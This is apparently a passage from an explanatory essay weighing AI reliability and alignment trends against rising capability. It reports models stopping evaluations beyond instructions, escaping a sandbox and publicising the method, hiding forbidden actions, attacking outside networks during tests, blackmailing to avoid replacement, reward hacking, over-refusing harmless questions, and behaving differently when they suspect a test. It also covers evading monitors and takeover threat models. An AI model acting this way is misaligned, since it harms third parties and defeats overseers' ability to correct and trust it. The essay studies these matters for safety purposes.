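A simpler test of reliability is to ask a model the same questions repeatedly and see whether it gets them right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) did this with 18 recent models and 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

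The strict score estimates the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. If it got a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Six right answers give 1, five give 5/15 and three or fewer give 0. The researchers multiply the results for the four variants. A single mistake in 24 answers therefore reduces a family's score from 1 to a third.

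The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. The drop would have been larger if their mistakes had been independent, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from inconsistency.

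A model gets no credit on the strict score for failing consistently, so the score avoids the problem with (2*p* − 1)². But the score includes accuracy and follows it closely. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right on 83.6% of single tries and had a strict score of 41.6%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was right on 83.8% and had a strict score of 44.7%. On these questions, more accurate models were nearly always more reliable.

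More reasoning also helped, though mainly with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. The score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, so improving perception may help more than longer reasoning.

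The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers or staff also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The researchers didn't measure how consistent people would be over 16 tries.

### Missing scores and rising incident counts

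Other parts of trustworthiness are harder to track, partly because one can improve while another gets worse. Caution might protect someone in other settings, for example, but it made Claude Opus 5.5 less reliable on Humanity's First Exam. The model refused 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless, and these refusals lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

Stanford HAI describes sharper conflicts in an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) on models that analyse faces. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to stop anyone identifying one person's data, improved privacy on every dataset but worsened fairness, explainability and accuracy. Accuracy fell by up to 33 points. Training on more varied pictures improved robustness, explainability and accuracy while only slightly reducing privacy and fairness. No method improved every dimension of trust at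 once. These were specialised image models, so language models may face different trade-offs. Still, a single rate of progress for "trustworthiness" would hide conflicts like these.

Developers also publish too little to establish many of the trends. Stanford HAI looked for results from seven leading models on nine tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness, and most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the tests. By contrast, almost all the developers reported scores on the same well-known science and programming tests. Developers run their own safety tests, but outsiders can't easily compare the results between companies or years. Public scores are also hard to compare over time when the models tested change. On one leaderboard for made-up facts in summaries, the top models' error rates were 1.3% to 2.9% one year and 1.8% to 5.4% the next, for a different set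 of models.

Incident counts seem to measure harm more directly, but AI use grew along with them. Recorded incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, so if use grew by more than that, incidents per use fell. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 88% of organisations had adopted AI and that generative AI had reached 53% of the population within three years. Those figures show how widespread use has become, but not how much more people used AI in 2025 than in 2024.

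A survey reported by Stanford HAI partly avoids this problem by counting organisations. The share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both years. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These organisations' systems could have become less dependable, or the organisations could have used them more or got better at noticing problems.

### Can "outpacing" be measured without a common unit?

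Even with perfect data, the answer can depend on how gains are measured. In the Princeton figures, accuracy gained 3.7 times as many points as reliability. But overall reliability started at 0.73, so it could gain at most 0.27. Reliability still lags, but by much less, when gains are measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. Accuracy closed 66% of that distance and reliability closed 44%.

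In Humanity's First Exam, changing the scale can reverse the result:

| Newer model compared with older | Measure | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 → 5.2 | Score | 85.7% → 93.4% | 49.7% → 73.7% |
| | Gain in points | 7.7 | 24.0 |
| | Share of failures removed | 54% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | Score | 96.8% → 97.8% | 83.4% → 92.4% |
| | Gain in points | 1.0 | 9.0 |
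| | Share of failures removed | 31% | 54% |

Fable's strict score improved three times as fast as its ordinary accuracy when measured in points, but slightly more slowly when measured by the share of failures removed. Astra's strict score improved faster than its ordinary accuracy on both scales, although a one-point change in accuracy is well within the margin of error.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the same difficulty with their results in *New Paper*. A straight-line extension of the current trend would have agents reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That seems more realistic than a straight line, but it is still an assumption. They did choose their measures before running the experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked ones that would show a lag.

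If accuracy rises while another measure stays flat or falls, the two have not made equal progress, whatever scale is used. On GAIA, this is true of discrimination and of the overall reliability of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The reverse can also happen. Astra's chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries stayed at about 98% between versions, while its strict score rose by nine points.

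Three agents on Princeton's tracker have similar accuracies, between 49.9% and 52.8%, but their outcome consistency is 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73, so reliability must depend on something besides accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic work. Comparing old and new agents at the same accuracy, perhaps by giving the new ones harder tasks, would show whether developers have made agents more consistent, apart from making them more accurate.

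Whether an agent is reliable enough for a company to use depends on the job. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate an assistant that fails unpredictably 10% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues think agents doing high-stakes work without supervision would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets 97% right makes 30 mistakes a day. If its confidence is no lower on those 30 than on the rest, staff have to check all 1,000 to find them.

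## If newer models misbehave less often, is the danger smaller?

A more reliable agent can still do more harm in total if it handles more work. For example, if the refund agent's error rate halves but the company triples its workload, its daily mistakes rise from 30 to 45.

### Working out the total

In symbols, the earlier formula for total risk is

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of tasks people give a model, *p* is the chance of a serious failure on each task, and *h* is the average harm per failure. In this invented example, failures become ten times rarer while the other two quantities grow:

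| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month (*N*) | 1,000 | 20,000 | × 20 |
| Chance of a serious failure (*p*) | 1% | 0.1% | ÷ 10 |
| Average harm per failure (*h*) | $1,000 | $5,000 | × 5 |
| Expected harm a month | $10,000 | $100,000 | × 10 |

To keep expected harm at $10,000, the failure rate would have had to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

The newer model is still the better choice for any single task, since the expected harm per task falls from $10 to $5. It may also be better for the company. If each task earns $20, its monthly gain after expected harm rises from $10,000 to $300,000. More total harm is not in itself a reason to go back to the older model. But this reasoning is much less reassuring if the harm falls on people who don't share the gains, or if nobody can undo it.

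The three quantities also affect each other. When a model fails less often, people tend to give it more work and more access, and to supervise it less. Stronger models can also take on bigger jobs. By June 2026, according to METR (2026), AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks.

The chance of a serious failure, *p*, also has two parts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that for a model to cause harm through its own actions, it must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed. If attempts become ten times rarer but their chance of success rises from 2% to 20%, *p* stays the same. Attempts could succeed more often because the model is better at getting around safeguards or because people have stopped checking its work.

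### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

In April 2026, Anthropic published the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to a small group of customers. In the system card, its report on testing the model, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release on nearly every measure, meaning that the model's behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

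Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places. The clients can therefore end up in greater danger. Anthropic gave three reasons why its model was similar:

- A more capable model can do more damage if it has a bad aim or dangerously misunderstands a request.
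- It often does tasks in ways that wouldn't occur to an ordinary user, so its work is harder to check.
- It can work productively with more independence and more powerful tools, which gives people a reason to watch it less closely.

An Anthropic researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and tried to hide it.

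Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. Yet even those versions looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous leading model, in tests of what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic hadn't realised how risky they were when it first let staff use them, partly because its automated audits did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well.

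A later version of Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 in another test, in which Anthropic started models partway through tasks where they were already undermining research. It kept undermining the research in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

A model's risk can be the greatest so far and still be small. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A one-in-a-million danger that grows tenfold is still only one in 100,000. Whether the risk keeps growing matters more than its current size.

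### Could the failure rate itself start to rise?

In its explanation, Anthropic assumes that *p* keeps falling, or at least that attempts become rarer, while the stakes rise. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives similar reasons for expecting higher stakes: people will give stronger models more work and more access, and those models will have a better chance of escaping control if they try.

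But Redwood adds a reason to expect more attempts. As models become able to do more reasoning that people can't read, they may be more likely to become egregiously misaligned, meaning they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. Developers might fail to detect this or train it away. A long decline in ordinary misbehaviour would then be weak evidence about what comes next, because the new kind of failure would have a different cause.

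By Redwood's rough estimates, risk rises steeply with capability if a company makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. Models that make AI research three times faster would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems end up with power over the world. The equivalent chance is about 5% for models that make research ten times faster, and 25% for models that can just about do all of the research themselves.

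These numbers are guesses that Redwood calls very uncertain, and they leave out precautions developers may take. But if Redwood is right, safety work has to offset a hundredfold increase in risk between the first of these stages and the last.

### Is alignment improving fast enough?

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says he thinks models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He illustrates this with a graph that is "fake" because it shows his intuitions instead of measurements. Barak points out that models still sometimes behave dishonestly, exploit flaws in how people score them and give in to determined attackers, and that they are far from reliable and secure enough for high-stakes work.

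One reader asked what scale the alignment graph used. The answer matters because *N* and *h* multiply. Suppose *N* × *h* grows tenfold with each generation of models, starting from a failure rate of 4%:

| How the failure rate changes | Failure rate over three generations | Expected harm compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by one percentage point each time | 4%, 3%, 2% | 1, 7.5, 50 |
| Halves each time | 4%, 2%, 1% | 1, 5, 25 |
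| Falls tenfold each time | 4%, 0.4%, 0.04% | 1, 1, 1 |

Expected harm still grows quickly when the misbehavior rate falls by a steady number of percentage points, even though that decline looks like good progress on an ordinary graph. Barak agreed that errors should fall by some factor when capability increases tenfold, and that a gap between that reduction and the actual one could cause serious trouble.

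Other readers thought the essay was too optimistic about the trend. They argued that developers correct the misbehaviour they can see, so models will look better over time whether or not the underlying problem has gone away. Barak replied that the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited, because tests and monitoring are imperfect but useful, and people also notice the improvement in everyday use. A critic answered that everyday use could miss the same problems as the tests.

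Some also objected that safety researchers had expected present methods to fail only once models surpassed people and could do things that people can't evaluate. They are right that the current trend can't prove much, but their argument also makes the worry hard to test, since good behaviour by today's models would hardly count against it.

### What happened after Mythos Preview

Alignment did not improve with every release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model was the most capable the company had trained, but it was slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions at the time, so they were disposition failures. Anthropic still rated the model's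 alignment risk as very low.

Then, in July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the testers at UK AISI disclosed that models had gone beyond their limits during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models breaking into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic, which later found a fourth incident, had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model targeted people who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

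Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that everything around them was simulated. By September, it instead blamed two kinds of misalignment: recklessness in pursuing the task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Its experiments with Mythos 5 support this. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the same computer output without the earlier steps, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. They also returned to points in the original run and edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. The model then admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

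The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode.

These incidents also show that a low average failure rate can hide situations in which a model fails most of the time. Anthropic found the first three incidents after searching about 141,000 test records in which a model might have reached the internet. But when it recreated the kind of exercise that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

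Suppose a company gives a model a million tasks, of which 1,000 involve access to something valuable. The model fails on 30% of those 1,000 and 0.001% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is only about 0.03%, but about 300 of its 310 failures happen where they can do the most damage. To estimate *p* × *h* properly, the company needs to test the model on the dangerous tasks separately.

### Better behaviour, but a worse rating

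In Anthropic's recreated exercise, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They also showed the least biased reasoning on a new test among the models Anthropic had released since Claude 4.

If the fall from 80% to 30% is typical of real use, expected harm drops unless *N* × *h* grows by a factor of more than about 2.7. But the exercise recreates one unusual situation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

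Each release makes wider use more likely, though nobody has published a reliable figure for how fast the stakes are growing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the latest models in November, advertised a lower price and output up to 30% faster than the previous versions. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards, is open to all users, whereas Mythos Preview never had a general release.

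With Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", and it kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. The company attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after the incidents. This makes sense even though the newer models behave better, because a developer that learns its tests missed a serious problem should also be less confident in its next set of good results.

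### When a model suspects a test

A little arithmetic shows how far awareness of testing can distort a model's scores. Let *s* be the share of tests in which the model suspects that someone is testing it, *a* its failure rate when it does, and *b* its failure rate when it doesn't. The tests will show a failure rate of

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects 20% of tests, its measured failure rate is 8.2%. If a later version has the same two failure rates but suspects 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. Both versions are equally dangerous when they don't suspect a test, because they still fail 10% of the time.

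Awareness of testing seems to be increasing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer called cheema examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit records, Anthropic found strong signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected its choices. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures leave out cases in which the model noticed a test but didn't act on it, so awareness is probably more common.

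cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Even the direction is uncertain. A model might behave better because it expects someone to grade its honesty. But it might also behave worse because it thinks that nobody real will get hurt, so that its test results make it look more dangerous than it is.

The second possibility makes the results of Anthropic's recreated exercise harder to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back if they had thought the surroundings were real. But Mythos 5 had mistakenly given the same justification on the real internet.

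UK AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in simulated versions of their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they report that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems sensible, since otherwise mentioning a simulation could excuse almost anything a model did in a test.

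Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning, the model showed less biased reasoning on a new set of questions. But those questions were also a test, so the result can't settle the disagreement.

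Greater capability also makes an absence of warning signs less reassuring. Anthropic had argued that its earlier models weren't skilled enough to hide dangerous goals across a huge number of uses, so the absence of warning signs was good evidence that they had no such goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases.

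### The case that the danger is manageable

Most of the failures so far have been the kind that ordinary precautions can stop. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide evidence. It believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models also lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, and its new live monitors reliably blocked the same behaviour.

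A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Developers therefore can't rely on one kind of check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out changes to both training and security.

Barak considers the lack of significant scheming or collusion perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far. It means people can use models to monitor other models, including on work people can't reliably supervise on their own. Models could then keep improving after human feedback stops being good enough. Barak warns that this would change if models began to pursue hidden goals, since a monitor could ignore its instructions and protect the model it was supposed to watch.

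People can also limit *N* and *h* without changing the model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and urged customers not to use it where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. In the invented example, suppose the company gives the newer model only 5,000 tasks a month, and none where a failure would cost more than the old average of $1,000. Expected harm is then at most $5,000, half the older model's, and the company still gets five times as much work done. Barak compares this to aviation, where people restricted dangerous uses and invested heavily in safety.

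This argument is strong when the person who sets the limits also suffers from the failures, but weaker when a developer gains from wide use and the harm falls on strangers. Gray Swan's low cheating rates for the best models suggest that *p* can become very small on common tasks, but they don't show how much access is safe.

Outside reviewers have so far agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. Anthropic had argued that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because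 of the safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review but did neither.

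Their conclusion is good news about the models Anthropic had in July, but it gives little assurance about stronger ones. If limited capability keeps the risk low, each advance raises the risk unless safeguards or alignment improve enough to compensate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that dangerous abilities or inclinations change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was also low for the July models, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

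## Does capability carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does?

In 2022, Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, both argued that people should expect a model's inclinations to change suddenly as it grows. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) They think a model's abilities will hold up better than its good behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when the abilities carry over to new situations but the good behaviour does not.

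If they are right, capability and trustworthiness could rise together for years and then separate just when it matters most.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. At some point a model will work well far outside its training. People didn't evolve to build rockets, but they reached the Moon. In the same way, a model could master bioengineering without having practised each feat.
2. The world corrects false beliefs and bad plans.
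3. Nothing comparable corrects wrong goals.
4. Greater ability gives a model reasons to get around its restraints. Whatever its goal is, it will usually achieve less of it if someone shuts it down.
5. Developers can't safely train a model in the situations that matter most, because a failure there could be irreversible.

The second and third premises do most of the work. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 programming tasks, and the grader gives high marks to exactly those programs that users would want. One possible model tries to please users, and another tries to please the grader. For every training task *x*,

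reward of the first on *x* = reward of the second on *x*,

so training has no reason to prefer either. But a model that misunderstands how computer memory works loses reward on task after task until training fixes the misunderstanding. When the two models later meet a task where the grader would miss a flaw, they are equally skilled, but only one of them tells the user about it.

Soares says many different kinds of training lead a model to the same good ways of thinking, much as all sorts of sums teach the same arithmetic, but this doesn't determine what goals the model uses that thinking to pursue. Soares imagines a developer who trains a model not to persuade itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, and also to let its operators shut it down. In this scenario, after a jump in ability, the model keeps the first habit because it helps with almost everything, but loses the second because it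 interferes with pursuing its goals.

Developers can respond to the third premise by adding tasks on which the two goals lead to different rewards. Yudkowsky uses the fifth premise to answer that such tasks have to be safe enough to fail at, so the model's good behaviour must still carry over to very different, dangerous tasks. Yudkowsky expects that people could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries, but worries that they have to get it right the first time.

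The fourth premise depends on timing. One reader of Soares's essay asked why AI systems couldn't become superb scientists well before they pursue goals so coherently that they resist correction. Even if both abilities have the same underlying structure, they may not arrive together. The reader pointed out that matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but learning to harness huge amounts of energy didn't let people create matter in bulk. If there is a long gap, developers will have very capable AI systems to help with the problem before they face its worst form.

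### Does human evolution show what will happen?

Soares and Yudkowsky support the argument with human evolution, the only case they know of in which an optimising process produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, and it gave people hunger and sexual desire. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than trying to maximise their number of descendants. Their abilities carried over to the modern world without the "goal" of the process that produced them.

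In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that this happened for reasons that don't apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass on. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. Once people had culture, they could pass on some of their learning. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

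On this account, human capability jumped because an enormous amount of learning that had been going to waste was suddenly put to use. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They spend most of their computing power training one large model directly, and they can inspect it and intervene during training.

Pope also rejects the analogy as an example of a goal failing to generalise. Each generation learns afresh from its own surroundings, so people in the Stone Age and people in modern cities are more like two separately trained models than one model moved to a new setting.

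The first half of this reply is incomplete. A reader of Pope's essay pointed out that human abilities jumped again with farming, long after culture began, so something more general about intelligence may be involved. The second half is stronger because it removes the supposed example.

Human use of contraception is weak evidence about what trained models will do, whatever caused the jump in human capability. But the third premise doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution, because training can't distinguish between two goals that earn the same reward during training.

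Pope accepts that AI progress could speed up sharply, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather their own training data. Pope considers the second riskier because a model's values come mostly from its data, but still expects alignment methods to keep working through such jumps. Pope lists eight of these methods, including RLHF, and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that no advance would badly disrupt any of the methods, except some that depend on a model's internal structure. Anyone can test this by picking one method and one advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective.

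### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that good behaviour probably carries over to new situations better than capability does. One reason is that it is usually easier to tell whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models are often just a small addition to a language model, which suggests that a model that understands the world needs little more to predict what people value. A model that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume that it is bad and usually do fine, but being cautious can't make up for not knowing how to build a bridge.

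Millidge adds that people constantly write about their values, so models learn them from the same text as everything else. Developers can therefore now give a model written principles containing words like "harmful" and expect it to know what they mean. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article in an AI news publication, reports that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever be made to understand human values.

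But a model can know what people value without acting on it, as the MASK results and o3's cheating showed. Soares wrote in 2022 that good answers to moral dilemmas would not be reassuring, since understanding evolution doesn't make people want more descendants.

Judging work isn't always easier than doing it, either. Showing that a large program has no security holes can be harder than writing it, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment missed many errors even in short programs. Millidge concedes that a model trained hard against a reward model may find the reward model's flaws, and that it isn't fully clear how training instils values in the model that acts.

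Millidge's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to a judge than to the model being judged. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, reconciles the two sides partly by pointing out that they make different assumptions about how much an AI system acts on its own and how much people supervise it. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

### Does good behaviour spread when developers train it?

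Two OpenAI experiments tested this directly, with different results. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and computing power but not the extra training. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

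Training on health conversations alone also made the model behave better on other subjects, and training without any health or science examples improved its answers about health. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly. Good behaviour seems able to spread in the same way, which suggests that it is not just a collection of separate fixes for particular situations.

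The trained model also resisted prompts that told it to act harmfully. It held up better than a comparison model when the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less successful attempt. Before reasoning training, the researchers gave one model 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, gave another a similar number about systems that chose to behave badly, and gave a third neither. On questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In most ordinary chat tests, the first two scored about the same. On tasks where the models acted as agents, all three performed about equally on average.

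Reading stories about well-behaved AI systems may teach less than practising good behaviour and being rewarded for it. More surprisingly, scores on every chat test except one about blackmail improved during the later training, which covered only reasoning, mathematics and programming, with no safety training. This supports the same-step claim, at least for this model.

There is also some evidence for the worry about pleasing the grader. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without being prompted to. This doesn't prove that a model aims only for a good grade, because a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does. But it does make the second model in the programming example more than hypothetical.

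### A better year, and the cases it left out

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued in January 2026 that alignment increasingly looks solvable. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls getting nervous in early 2025, when the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on tests, lied and in some scenarios blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. Leike circulated a warning inside Anthropic, but writes that it "didn't age well".

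Anthropic measures alignment mainly with automated audits. One model sets up a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. Another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too.

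To stop blackmail and similar behaviour, Anthropic simply added some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for its reward model. The behaviour fell to almost zero in Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later models. Anthropic also found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. Removing that data made the model both less suspicious and better behaved, so suspicion probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

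This is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning must make models steadily worse. It is weaker evidence against Soares, who predicted that models would do better on alignment tests before the turn and that this would create false confidence. Leike also says developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. If people couldn't, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise hard tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress.

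Leike's plan is for developers to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust to do it, instead of aligning a superintelligence directly. They could check its work because it is in their own field. Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code, so the first of Pope's two routes to faster progress had begun. A reader objected that copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and that science corrects itself because people make different ones.

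Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment work, had reached a more worried conclusion in November 2025. Hubinger thought that current models were pretty well aligned, but that developers had met only the easy versions of the problem:

- They hadn't yet had to supervise a system whose work was beyond their understanding.
- The misaligned characters that models had adopted were easy to spot, often because they wrote out their bad intentions. A more capable model can play a character that hides them better.
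- Models had received little training on long real-world projects. Running a business for profit over many months, for example, directly rewards gathering resources and influence.

Transformer reports that another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left an AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, and that each aligned model can help align a slightly stronger one. Hubinger answers that a misaligned model could do lasting damage even if it weren't powerful enough to take over the world. If it helped design its successor, it could pass on its own aims to a more capable model, which could then pursue them. Their main disagreement is about whether each increase in capability is small enough for the previous model, and the people using it, to notice if the new model is misaligned.

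In the security incidents of mid-2026, which came after both essays, Claude's hacking skills carried over from exercises to real companies' networks, but its restraint did not. That looks like a small version of what Soares predicted. But Anthropic found no hidden goal, and its later models did better in the recreated exercise, so developers may have partly repaired the failure.

### Do models fail on purpose or at random?

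The sharp left turn would be most dangerous if a model pursued a wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistent models' failures are. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from run to run. The paper's main measure, error incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely random.

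For programming tasks, they looked at which automatic tests a model's code passed. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, its squared error is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias² and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. Here are three invented agents, each facing ten tests:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes five tests and always fails the other five | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
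| Passes each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The last agent is the most reliable of the three, but its errors are also the most incoherent, because the incoherence measure describes the kind of error and not the amount.

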